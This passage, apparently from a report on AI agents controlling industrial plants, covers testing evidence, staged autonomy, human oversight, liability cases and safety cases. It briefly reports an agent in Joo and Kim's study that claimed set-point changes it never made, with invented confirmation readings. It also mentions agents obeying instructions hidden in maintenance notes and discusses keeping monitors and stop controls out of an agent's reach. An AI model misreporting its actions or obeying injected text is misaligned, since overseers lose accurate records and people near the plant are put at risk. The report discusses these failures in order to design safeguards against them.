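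Restarting the evaluation from zero for each new version is probably too strict. The company can replay old situations to the new version and compare its choices with the old version's. This takes little effort and would catch many problems. But if the new version picks 84 °C where the old one picked 80 °C, the log doesn't show how the reactor would have behaved at 84 °C, so engineers have to rely on simulation or judgement. A new prompt or tool raises the same problem, so the management of change review is a good time to decide how much of the old evidence still counts.

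### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

Published experiments with language models are nowhere near 300,000 cases. They are more useful for learning how agents fail than how often.

The example of the machine with a light curtain comes from a test that Taukoor and colleagues published in November 2026. The test has 15 such pairs of cases, and a model got a pair right only if it allowed the command in the safe case and refused it in the dangerous one. Without data on the machine's state, no model could reliably tell the two apart, even when it had the safety rules. With the data, Mistral Small 24B got 13 pairs right, Qwen 2.5 14B got 11, Mistral 7B got 4 and Llama 3.1 8B got none.

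The same experiment shows how accuracy percentages can mislead. Given only the commands, Mistral 7B allowed all of them and Mistral Small refused all of them. Because 33 of the 50 test cases were dangerous, Mistral Small scored 66% and Mistral 7B scored 34%, although neither got any pair right. A supplier who quotes an accuracy figure should also report what an agent that always refuses would have scored.

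*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on harder jobs. Six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote controller programs for 100 tasks, and the programs were run in simulated plants under 473 combinations of task and conditions. GPT-5.5's programs completed 84% of the easy cases but only 24.5% of the hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment. In one kind of mistake, the program closes a gripper, waits a fixed time and raises the lift without checking the grip. If the gripper is slow, the lift leaves the part behind.

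Some programs finished the job but broke a safety rule, so Kim and colleagues counted success and safety separately. They also checked each program's format and connections before running it. When GPT-5.5's program passed that check, it still failed or broke a safety rule in 37% of cases.

An oracle can be wrong. In one of their examples, AI agents wrote both a program and its checks. The program passed but got stuck in the plant, because it waited for confirmation that the next machine had received a part before letting go of the part. The checks missed the error because they contained the same misunderstanding. A deployer should therefore make sure that whoever writes the program does not also write its acceptance tests.

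PLCWorld does not yet closely represent the reactor. It tests programs that a model writes in advance, whereas the reactor's agent changes set points while the process runs. Nobody has compared PLCWorld's simulated plants with measurements from real equipment.

The fault study by Vyas and colleagues, published in June 2026, comes closer to showing whether an agent is reliable enough. As in the earlier design by Vyas and Mercangöz, a simulation and fixed rules screened the agent's proposals. On a simulated mixing unit, GPT-4.1-mini recovered from the fault in all 60 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 51, although the five faults in the results table account for only 50 of each model's runs. On the simulated reactor, GPT-4.1-mini recovered in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23. When the cooling valve stuck almost shut, GPT-4o-mini found an acceptable response in only 4 of 10 runs. In the other six, a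 conventional fallback took over, so they did not end in accidents.

By the rule of three, 60 successes in 60 simulated tests only rule out failure rates above about 5%. An agent that failed at that rate on 200 changes a day would fail ten times a day. The simulation also can't test how the agent responds to a fault that nobody has modelled.

Results like these depend heavily on the checks around the model. In an earlier part of their work, Vyas and Mercangöz asked models to find a route from a faulty state to normal operation through a network of permitted steps. On the largest networks, GPT-4o found a correct route 80% of the time on the first attempt, and every time once a checker had reported its errors.

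*OperAItor* (2026) compares different kinds of check on a simulated reactor and distillation plant. With a small Llama model as the agent, the plant stopped 13 times without any checks, 7 times with fixed rules, and 15 times when a second language model judged the agent's proposals instead. A company should test the agent and its checks together, and test them again if either changes.

A plant may stay stable in tests because the model reasons well, or because the model can choose only from a short list of actions that a simulation has already screened. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026) examines this question using the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant. If the screening accounts for most of the stability, conventional alarm rules might do as well with less risk. A deployer can check this by running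 the same tests without the language model.

Most of these tests cover only part of what makes a proposed action acceptable. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) is a fuller test that judges the action separately from the diagnosis. An agent might correctly recognise a loss of cooling but base its response on a flow meter it has reason to distrust. An action fails, regardless of its other scores, if the evidence for it is bad, if the agent has misunderstood the hazard or lacks the authority to act, or if the predicted result is unacceptable. Sometimes the right answer is to wait or to call a person.

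So far Misra and colleagues have written cases for one reactor and one distillation column, and they report no results for any model. All the cases are public, so a developer could train a model on them. Misra and colleagues also warn that no score amounts to permission to deploy an agent.

Taukoor's team used four small models that anyone can download, and the two studies by Vyas and his co-authors used models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1-mini, along with small Llama models. PLCWorld tested more capable models, but none of these experiments included the strongest models on sale in December 2026, which would probably do much better and might well get all 15 of the paired commands right. Even that result would only rule out an error rate above about one pair in five.

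### Giving the agent authority in stages

A careful deployer can learn a good deal more than this by giving the agent a little more control at a time.

| Stage | What happens at the reactor | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The agent runs a simulated reactor through thousands of faults | Bad decisions in rare emergencies | Anything the simulation leaves out |
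| Hardware in the loop | The real controller and limit checker run a simulated reactor | Delays, wrong units, a lost minus sign | Real chemistry and faulty sensors |
| Shadow running | The agent proposes changes from live data, but operators run the plant | Mistakes caused by real readings and notes | The effects of the agent's own changes |
| Limited authority | The agent moves one set point by up to 1 °C during the day shift | How the plant responds to the agent | Start-ups, night shifts, larger moves |
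| Wider authority | The company adds set points, range and hours one step at a time | Slower problems, such as wear | Events too rare to have happened yet |

Shadow running provides a lot of evidence for relatively little effort. At 200 proposals a day, five weeks without a bad proposal would give the company the 6,900 it needs for the top row of the first table. Engineers wouldn't have to read them all, because software could run each one through the limit checker and a simulation and pick out the doubtful ones. However, the operators keep the reactor in familiar conditions, and the agent never has to recover from a bad decision it made an hour earlier, so shadow results may overstate its reliability.

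Before each stage starts, the company should write down what counts as a failure and how many failures it will accept. Otherwise a manager with a deadline will be tempted to explain failures away. A dangerous command that the limit checker blocks should count, even though it caused no harm.

The company should also count from the plant's own log, because an agent's reports can be false. Joo and Kim found that in at least four of their 14 live runs on the air-handling plant, the agent reported set-point changes it had never made. In one run, it issued no commands for over three hours but reported five changes, four of them with invented confirmation readings. When it detected that the set point hadn't moved, it attributed this to the plant.

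After a model update, the agent should go back a few stages. A week of simulation and five weeks of shadow running take much less time than another four years of operation, though they provide much weaker evidence of reliability.

### Whether a good record justifies more autonomy

There is a good case that operating data can show whether an agent is reliable enough. The data come from the real plant, with its leaks, worn valves and badly written maintenance notes, and they build up quickly when many sites use the same agent. If 110 reactors each let it make 200 changes a day, they would reach 300,000 changes in two weeks and 30 million in less than four years. Fifty forklifts that each run 6,000 hours a year would reach 300,000 hours in one year. If no dangerous event occurred in those hours, the record would be enough to show a rate below one per 100,000 hours. With a limit checker and a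 trip in place, the company can usually learn from a mistake without anyone getting hurt.

The agent can be an improvement without being perfect. Suppose the plant's operators make one dangerous change in every 10,000. Five months of changes with no dangerous ones would show that the agent is better, and keeping people in charge after that could be more dangerous than letting the agent run the plant.

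The history of the American telephone network supports both sides. Littlewood and Strigini mention that its switches, which ran complex software, reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year. Then on 15 January 1990, a fault in a recent software update caused problems that spread from switch to switch and badly disrupted AT&T's long-distance network for about nine hours, as much downtime as the limit allowed in 180 years.

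The 110 reactors would have the same weakness, because they would share one model and probably receive updates at about the same time. Their combined record also would not apply equally to every site. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and that nobody at the time knew how to predict its reliability for one user from its reliability for another. A record from 109 reactors making one plastic is therefore limited evidence about a reactor that makes something else.

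An agent's operating record may also leave out emergencies. If operators switch the agent off whenever several alarms sound at once, it can run for ten years without facing an emergency. The company might then cite those ten years as a reason to leave the agent on during one, even though the record contains no evidence of how it would perform.

An agent's operating record covers only the actions it has been allowed to take. If an agent has adjusted one of a reactor's set points by up to 1 °C for two years without incident, that is good evidence that it can continue to do so safely. It is much weaker evidence that the agent can safely move five set points by 10 °C, because the larger moves could take the reactor into conditions in which the agent has never operated.

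This still allows more autonomy, but favours adding it in small steps. Littlewood and Strigini accept that a series of small improvements can build justified trust, provided the parts of the system interact in simple ways and the safety monitors stay as independent as possible. At the reactor, the company could reasonably go from 1 °C to 2 °C after a good year, because the limit checker and a well-tested trip would probably contain a mistake. But that good year would be a poor reason to test the trip less often.

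### What better evidence would look like

One plant can get a reasonable answer in five months for rates of around 1 in 10,000, but plants would have to pool their data for rates of 1 in 10 million. Suppliers would need to keep the same model version in service for several years, and each plant would need to report every dangerous command, including blocked ones, along with how long the agent ran and in what conditions. Companies may hesitate to report this, since an injured person's lawyers could ask for the reports.

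Better experiments would take less time. Researchers could test the strongest current models on a simulation that engineers have checked against a real plant, using hidden cases written by people who didn't build the agent, and compare the results with those of a conventional control program. A year of shadow running at several plants, with the agent proposing changes but not making them, would be better still. If the agent proposed dangerous changes no more often than the conventional program, the case against giving it limited authority would be much weaker.

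Even with pooled data, the 110 plants would have to run the same agent for about 270 years without a dangerous change to show that the reactor could meet its target with no trip and no limit checker.

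## Can people monitor an agent and override it in time?

Since testing can't show that the reactor's agent is safe enough to run unprotected, many companies will have a person supervise it. People do this fairly well when something alerts them and they have several minutes to act, but badly when they have to watch for a rare mistake. They can't intervene in time when a forklift is two seconds from hitting a worker.

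"Human oversight" can mean at least four jobs. To compare them, suppose a command for a bad set point makes the reactor heat up by 1.5 °C a minute from 80 °C. An alarm sounds at 95 °C and the trip acts at 110 °C, so the operators have 20 minutes from the command to the trip, and 10 from the alarm. A real runaway would leave them less time, because it speeds up as it gets hotter.

| Job | Notice | Understand | Do | Time allowed |
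|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each change | One bad request among thousands of good ones | What the new set point will do to the reaction | Refuse it | No fixed limit, but a new request comes every 7.2 minutes on average |
| Supervise, with power to stop | A trend on a screen, without a prompt | Whether the agent is causing it | Stop the agent and restore a safe set point | 20 minutes |
| Answer an alarm | The alarm, perhaps among many others | What set it off | Carry out the written response | 10 minutes |
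| Take over after a failure | That the agent has stopped or gone wrong | The state it left the reactor in | Run the process by hand | Minutes to begin, perhaps days to keep going |

In the warehouse, a forklift moving at 2 metres a second reaches a worker 3 metres away in 1.5 seconds. A supervisor watching fifty trucks on a screen would not find the right one in that time. The supervisor can close an aisle or slow the fleet in advance, but preventing that collision depends on the scanner.

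### Approving 200 changes a day

Approvals would cost $400,000 a year, enough to keep one person on duty day and night at about $46 an hour. That person would receive 1.4 requests every ten minutes.

The closest published guidance is about alarms. The main sources are EEMUA 191, from an association of companies that run industrial plants, and the American standard ISA-18.2. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (IChemE Safety Centre, 2021), which draws on both, gives a target of about one alarm every ten minutes for each operator's console and rates anything above two as poor. The reasoning is that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the process recover. Approvals alone, at 1.4 every ten minutes, would exceed the target. Adding alarms at the target rate on the same console would bring the total to 2.4, which is in the poor range.

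Reviewing a request for approval can take less time than handling an alarm, since nothing has gone wrong yet. But the operator has other work, and requests will probably bunch up when the process is unsettled. The guide also suggests that only about 5% of alarms should have the highest priority. A company that sorted its approvals the same way would send a person 10 urgent requests a day, an average of one every 2.4 hours, which is much more manageable.

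The rarity of dangerous changes is a worse problem than workload. Covering one seat around the clock takes about five people. If one change in 100,000 is dangerous, each person will see a dangerous one about once in seven years. If the limit checker removes 90% of those first, each will see one about once in 68 years, and most would retire without ever seeing one.

People are bad at checking automation that is usually right. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task, and gave some of them a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. Both groups could see the same accurate gauges. Many students also followed the aid's advice when the gauges contradicted it. Psychologists call this automation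 bias, and it also appeared in related experiments with professional pilots.

A trained operator should do better than a student, but the aid in the experiment failed far more often than once in 100,000 times, so the students had more reason to be suspicious than an operator would. The earlier assumption that an approver catches half of the bad changes therefore looks reasonable, and possibly optimistic. The experiment also predates language models, which can supply a fluent reason with every request. That reason might help the operator spot a mistake or make the mistake more convincing.

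### Watching for something to go wrong

A supervisor who doesn't approve each change makes fewer decisions but gets no prompt to check the agent's work. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked people to monitor an automated engine display while doing two other tasks. They caught only about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but more than 80% when it kept switching between high and low. People whose only task was monitoring caught nearly all the failures.

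A plant could apply this result by giving the supervisor no other work, which is expensive, or by staging occasional failures so that the supervisor keeps expecting them. Airports similarly insert fake images of weapons into the X-ray pictures their screeners check.

US courts have long expected people to watch automatic controls. In July 1947 an army fighter on autopilot hit a small plane over Wauseon, Ohio, and killed both people in it. The army pilot didn't know about the collision until he got back to base. He said he had looked in every direction every 15 seconds, but at 220 miles an hour he would have flown nearly a mile between looks. In *Brouse v. United States* (1949), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio held the government liable and called the duty to keep a constant lookout under "robot control" unavoidable.

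The judge didn't say whether a look every 15 seconds could ever be enough, and also found that the pilot had broken the flying rules. But how much can change between looks is a useful measure for other machines. An operator who checks the reactor every five minutes will find it at most 7.5 °C hotter than at the last check, which leaves time to act.

The death of Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 is a well-documented case of failed supervision. One of Uber's self-driving test cars hit her as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent and that the braking it was permitted to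 use could not prevent it. The design relied on the operator to act at that point, but she had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It described the actual operator's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, so Uber should have expected something like it. Uber had removed a second operator from its test cars and rarely reviewed how the remaining operators behaved, although it had the means to. It had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking without fully replacing it.

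The reactor's supervisor has 20 minutes, more than 200 times as long as the Uber operator had. That makes human supervision a more credible safeguard in a chemical plant than on a road, and a court may be less forgiving of a supervisor who misses the problem. The extra time doesn't help with slow damage, such as cracks in the vessel, because nothing will look unusual during any single shift. Someone has to review months of data to find the damage.

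### Ten minutes after an alarm

With alarms, operators don't have to watch constantly. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* includes the principles that every alarm should have a defined response and that operators should have enough time to carry it out before the situation gets worse.

Like a limit checker, an operator who answers an ordinary alarm can be credited with reducing risk by at most a factor of 10, which means a failure probability of 0.1. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* explains that if a company claims more than this, the alarm and the operator's response count as a safety instrumented system, like the trip. The British edition of IEC 61511 allows an operator to be part of such a system, but the company must then justify the person's reliability as carefully as the equipment's.

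At the reactor, the factor of 10 would cut the dangerous commands that get past the limit checker from 0.073 to 0.0073 a year. With the existing trip, the reactor would then run away about once in 27,000 years, which easily meets the company's target. But engineers can't credit the alarm with this reduction if it runs through the ordinary control system. They count at most two functions in that system, and the agent's command and the limit checker are already two, so the alarm needs its own thermometer and electronics. The factor of 10 also becomes hard to defend if the reactor heats up at 3 °C a minute instead of 1.5, because the operator then has only five minutes.

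Alarms also tend to arrive together. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) studied 37 operator consoles in refineries and petrochemical plants, and only about a third met the target of one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation. Alarms come much faster in emergencies. Before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators faced 275 alarms in 11 minutes. *Plug Holes in Swiss Cheese Model* (2017) describes how operators then focus on one problem and ignore alarms about another, or misread an alarm because they misunderstand what is happening. A failure probability of 0.1 is therefore not a reliable estimate during a flood of alarms.

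AI might help by sorting the alarms. Two of HSE's human factors inspectors, Nixon and Johnson, see potential in such tools but think they will need careful design and regulatory scrutiny. A company should at least not let the agent that sets the temperature also choose which temperature alarms people see. Otherwise, one misunderstanding by the agent could both overheat the reactor and hide the alarms that would warn people.

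### Taking over by hand

An override only helps if someone decides to use it. In *The Medford* (1946), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York, a ship called the *Barry* was on automatic steering when it collided in fog. A quartermaster at his post could have taken over within seconds, but nobody had switched to hand steering when the fog came into view. A plant can avoid this by writing down beforehand which events end the agent's control, such as a failed sensor or two alarms at once.

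The person who takes over also has to be able to run the process. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security...*, describes a November report by the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group. The coalition cited a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. In an earlier SANS survey, 56% of organisations had a documented and practised plan for reduced or manual operation during a cyber incident. The questions differ, so the figures don't show a decline, but they suggest that many more organisations have a plan than could follow it for more than 48 hours.

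Both surveys cover the loss of much more than an agent. When the reactor's agent stops, the controllers still hold their set points and the screens still work. But the agent would have made 400 changes over 48 hours, and operators who last ran the reactor themselves a year ago can't simply keep running it the way the agent did. They need an older, simpler way of running the process and regular practice at it. Planned model updates are a sensible time to practice, since the agent has to be off anyway.

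### When the supervisor takes the blame

An Arizona prosecutor decided that Uber was not criminally liable for Herzberg's death (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). The operator was charged with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation (Newsday, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, 2023). Uber settled quickly with the family (*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*), so no civil court decided whether the company had been negligent.

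The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the nearest human absorbs the blame and so protects the company and its technology.

A chemical company can't shift civil liability this way as easily, because employers in the US and the UK are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work. If an operator carelessly approves the set point that causes the accident, the injured scaffolder can sue the company for the operator's mistake as well as its own. The agent's supplier has more to gain from shifting liability. It can require the customer's staff by contract to check every action, then blame them after an accident if they didn't.

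Tesla tried a similar defence in the Florida case *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, which killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly hurt Dillon Angulo. McGee admitted that driving safely was his responsibility, and that he would have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away if he had been watching.

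In its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida still sent the case to a jury. McGee's admission didn't make him the only cause, and there was evidence that Autopilot's design encouraged drivers to become complacent. The car had detected the stop sign, the Chevrolet and a pedestrian but didn't brake or warn him. It had also recorded 23 "strikeouts" in three months, each time shutting Autopilot off because he wasn't paying attention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. Tesla had the records but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

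In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Tesla's share of the damages was $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026)). Tesla has appealed.

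In its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the appeal court to reverse a verdict over a crash involving Autopilot. The victims' lawyers had argued that the car should have kept Autopilot off unsuitable roads, watched the driver with a camera, and braked for obstacles outside its lane. The Chamber replies that these features weren't customary in 2019 and that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash. It adds that braking for objects beside the road could cause rear-end collisions, and that carmakers will stop offering new safety features if each one obliges them to add several more.

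The Chamber's objection to judging a 2019 car by later standards is fair, but it is less persuasive for an industrial agent because engineers already know how to build the equivalent safeguards. A company can restrict the conditions in which the agent acts, check that its supervisor is paying attention, and install a barrier that works when the supervisor is not paying attention. The verdict is a limited precedent, though, because it concerned a product's maker and an ordinary driver under Florida law, whereas a plant's supervisor is a trained professional working for the deployer.

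It also mattered who was hurt. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that a driver with that share of the fault would have recovered nothing in most states. An operator burned in the runaway could lose a suit against the agent's supplier for the same reason if a jury mostly blamed the operator for not stepping in.

A company that appoints a supervisor has a good argument that it took care if that person had enough time, could see what was happening, was free to stop the agent, and did the job well when someone checked. Otherwise, the appointment mostly determines who will be blamed. The company's records can also count against it, for example if the log shows that the night shift approves every change in two seconds, including changes that take an engineer five minutes to assess. The company is in much the same position as Tesla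 with its 23 strikeouts if its managers never read the log, and in a worse one if they read it and do nothing.

### The case for approving every action

Mandatory approval still has advantages. If the approver is away, the agent's proposed change isn't made, which is usually safer than letting the agent act. An approver may know things that no sensor measures, such as that a scaffolder is working beside the reactor. People can also object to a change that looks odd but breaks no written rule, which a limit checker would let through. CISA and its partners add that human involvement keeps operators trained for emergencies.

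Requiring approval is easiest to justify for actions that are rare and hard to undo, such as starting the reactor, adding a catalyst or sending forklifts into an area where people are working. The operator might see three such requests a day and have half an hour for each. It also makes sense during an agent's first weeks, when nobody knows much about its mistakes and frequent refusals would be a useful warning.

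Requiring a person to approve routine changes takes a lot of attention and brings little benefit. It may also make the rest of the plant less safe if managers rely on the approver and test the safety trip less often. An approver who misses half of the bad changes is therefore worth having only if everyone knows that half get through.

### Controlling what the agent may do

Alternatively, people could set the limit checker's rules in advance and see only the requests that exceed them. Approving every change requires someone's attention around the clock, or 168 person-hours a week. Three engineers could review the agent's limits and blocked commands in a weekly two-hour meeting, which would take six person-hours. They could examine a week of data together and ask for a simulation before deciding, which an operator who gets a request every seven minutes can't do.

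This arrangement suits human abilities better, but it depends on how well the limits are set. Two set points can each be within range and still be dangerous together. Engineers may also start widening the range every month because nothing has happened yet. The company can reduce that risk by having wider limits expire unless someone justifies them again.

The reactor probably needs limits for routine changes, approval for rare and irreversible ones, and an independent alarm with a written response.

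### Monitors and stop controls the agent can't reach

Monitoring and override don't work if the agent can interfere with them. The record of commands should come from the limit checker or the controller, and the agent's account should not have permission to edit it. CISA and its partners also recommend logging AI actions under their own identity, separate from those of people and ordinary machines. Otherwise, an investigator can't tell whether the agent or the night operator raised the temperature.

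A stop control should cut the agent's connection to the controller instead of sending the agent a message to stop. In a plant, this could be a key switch in the control room that disables the agent's write access at the controller. The wiring should not pass through any computer the agent can use. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, similarly requires that the stop be available at all times and override other functions, and that resetting the button not restart the machine. McGee's repeated resets suggest that after a second stop in one shift, someone other than the operator should have to turn the agent back on.

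The control room needs separate controls for stopping the agent and stopping the process, because shutting off a reactor's stirrer or cooling at the wrong moment could cause the accident the operator is trying to prevent. One control should disconnect the agent and restore a safe set point, and the other should trip the reactor. Operators should be able to use either without asking permission or justifying the lost production at the time.

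The company also has to decide what happens if the connection fails while nobody is watching. Engineers commonly use a watchdog, a timer in the controller that checks for a signal every few seconds. If the signal stops, the controller removes the agent's authority and moves gradually to a preset safe temperature. A forklift that loses contact can usually stop where it is, though it should avoid blocking a fire exit.

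A watchdog can miss a failure, because a program can go on sending its signal while the model behind it is stuck or badly wrong. Each set point could therefore expire after, say, 30 minutes unless the agent renews it and the renewal passes the limit checker again. Operators should test all of this regularly by pulling the cable and watching what the plant does, because an untested stop control could fail when it is needed, as the switch at Buncefield did.

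### What would settle the question

Researchers could compare these arrangements in a control-room simulator. Experienced operators would oversee the same agent for several weeks, some approving every change and others handling only exceptions and alarms. The researchers would insert dangerous commands at unpredictable times and measure how many the operators caught and how long they took to make the reactor safe. Distinguishing a 50% catch rate from an 80% one would take about 40 of these commands per arrangement. The results would be most useful if some operators had worked with the agent for months without a fault, because complacency takes time to develop.

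A plant can run its own version of this test by sending operators one harmless fake request a week and having software block any they approve. This would produce 40 results in about nine months. The test would probably also make operators more alert, which helps the plant, though it would be a problem for researchers.

The legal side depends partly on the appeal in *Benavides*. If the Eleventh Circuit upholds the verdict, suppliers will find it harder to rely on an instruction to watch the product at all times. If it accepts the Chamber's argument, suppliers will have more reason to write that instruction into every contract, and deployers will need to know whether their staff can follow it.

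## What evidence of reasonable care a deployer could show

A deployer's best evidence of reasonable care is dated records from before the accident. They should show that the company knew how its agent could fail, protected people in ways that didn't depend on the agent, checked that the protection worked, and fixed the problems it found. Explanations written afterwards are much weaker evidence. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a US railway wanted to use a statement that its engine driver, who had since died, gave two days after a level-crossing accident. The Supreme Court refused to treat the statement as an ordinary business record because its main use was "in litigating, not in railroading".

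Suppose an AI agent controlling a reactor raises the temperature set point, a limit checker allows the change, and the trip valve jams. The runaway reaction injures a contractor's scaffolder and the family next door. The company would want to already have records on file that day showing it had taken reasonable care.

| Record | Legal question | Who makes it, and when | How an opposing expert would attack it |
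|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for choosing an agent | Was it reasonable to use one here? | Plant manager, before buying it | It counts the savings but ignores conventional control |
| Hazard analysis that names agent failures | What should the company have foreseen? | Operators and engineers, before start-up and at each review | "Agent error" is a single line with no causes |
| Drawing of the trip's separate equipment | Could the agent have disabled the trip? | Control engineer, after every wiring or network change | It omits a cable that somebody added later |
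| Test reports for a named model version | Could the company rely on this agent? | Integrator and a separate tester, before each version runs | A different version or prompt was running |
| Reviews of new models, prompts and tools | Did anyone competent consider this change? | Process engineer, before each change | The signature is later than the change |
| Limits on the agent's authority | Would a tighter limit have been worth its cost? | Process engineer, before start-up and weekly | The limits grew every month without new evidence |
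| Tamper-evident logs | What happened, and did the breach cause it? | Limit checker and controller, automatically | Entries are missing or the clocks disagree |
| Override drills | Could staff have stopped it in time? | Shift supervisors, every few months | Only the day shift took part, and it had warning |
| Staff competence records | Did the company choose and train its supervisors properly? | Training manager, before a person's first shift and yearly | They prove attendance, not skill |
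| Supplier disclosures | What did the company know, and who else is at fault? | Developer and integrator, at purchase and after each new fault | The company received a warning and did nothing |
| Near-miss reports and the action taken | Did the company respond to warnings? | Operators the same day, then the manager responsible for the fix | The same recommendation stayed open for a year |

A deployer can easily neglect to record why it chose an agent, because the agent is already running by the time anyone asks. CISA and its partners give an invented example of such a record, in which a company considering AI to predict generator failures sets its targets beforehand, including 25% less downtime and few false alarms. For the reactor, the fair comparison is with a conventional optimising program. The limit checker costs $60,000 a year and leaves an expected annual loss of $18,250. If the conventional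 program needed no checker and made no dangerous changes, the agent would have to save at least $78,250 a year more than that program to be worth using. A company that never made this comparison might learn at trial that its agent saved less than that.

The hazard analysis should describe the agent's possible mistakes as specifically as it describes a stuck valve. The agent might lose a minus sign, act on an old reading, obey an instruction hidden in a maintenance note, or make two changes that are safe separately but dangerous together. Each entry needs a cause, a consequence and a safeguard. If an accident happens in one of these ways, the company can't claim it was unforeseeable, but it can show what precautions it took.

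Training records are more convincing if they show that staff were tested. CISA and its partners suggest teaching staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or their own senses. During an exercise, an instructor could have the agent report a false temperature and see whether the operator checks an independent thermometer.

According to the same guidance, plants should also require suppliers to disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. A disclosure helps show reasonable care if the plant responded by tightening the AI's limits, but it counts against a plant that ignored it, so the plant should keep a record of its response with the disclosure.

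### How a tamper-evident log works

Each entry in a tamper-evident log includes a hash, a short code that a program calculates from the previous entry. If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one in the next entry. Somebody who controlled the whole log could hide the change by recalculating every later hash, so the company should send the latest hash to an outsider, such as its insurer, every night. Once a hash has been sent, nobody at the plant can change the entries before it unnoticed.

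The method can't prove that the entries were true or complete when they were recorded. Mismatched clocks can also make events appear out of order. For example, if the agent's server runs two minutes ahead of the controller, a command that caused an alarm can look like a response to it.

The log should record what the agent read and did, along with the model version and settings. An expert needs all of this to give the same model the same information and see what it does. The model's answers may still vary, so the expert would have to repeat the test many times.

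Storage is cheap enough that a deployer can't justify deleting records to save money. If each change takes 50 kilobytes to record, 200 changes a day take up less than 4 gigabytes a year. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs from high-risk systems is much too short for proving reasonable care in court, because in England an injured adult usually has three years to sue, and an injured child has until the age of 21.

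### The safety case

Besides good records, a deployer needs an explanation of why its reactor was safe enough. Engineers in several industries write that explanation as a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They start with a claim and divide it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence that somebody can check.

Suppose the company has bought the better trip, which fails 1 time in 1,000, and the agent has run for a year without making a dangerous change. The company wants to claim that the reactor will run away less than once in 10,000 years while the agent controls its temperature.

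| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent makes at most 3 dangerous changes a year | 73,000 changes by this model version, none of them dangerous |
| The limit checker stops at least 90% of dangerous changes | In a test, it blocked all 30 dangerous commands |
| The trip fails at most 1 time in 1,000 | Failure records for this equipment, and proof tests done on time |

The first two rows use the rule of three. The argument that joins the rows is a multiplication:

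3 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0003 runaways a year, or one in about 3,300 years

So the evidence doesn't support the claim, although nothing has gone wrong. The company could limit the agent to 66 changes a day, which would reduce the possible dangerous changes to about one a year and just meet the target. Another clean year with the same model version would justify 88 a day. The multiplication is also valid only if the agent's mistakes don't make the checker or the trip more likely to fail, and the drawing and the change reviews are the evidence for that.

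The best-known standard for safety cases about autonomous machines is UL 4600, Underwriters Laboratories' *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020). It uses driverless road vehicles as its main example, though many of its questions apply to other machines. It requires a record of hazards but lets the company decide how to find them. It sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk, so a court would still have to ask who chose the target of 10,000 years.

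UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that could prove the safety case wrong once the machine is in use. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that companies need them because software keeps changing and situations arise that designers didn't foresee. The reactor's indicator could be the number of dangerous commands, including blocked ones. If the true rate were one a year, two in a given quarter would happen less than 3% of the time. A company that saw two should suspend the agent and reconsider its argument.

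Safety cases may soon matter more in US law. According to UL Standards & Engagement, the nonprofit behind UL 4600, a bill called the BUILD America 250 Act would require makers of automated trucks that cross state lines to provide safety cases. The makers would have to show that their trucks are at least as safe as conventional ones.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft's safety case had taken nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

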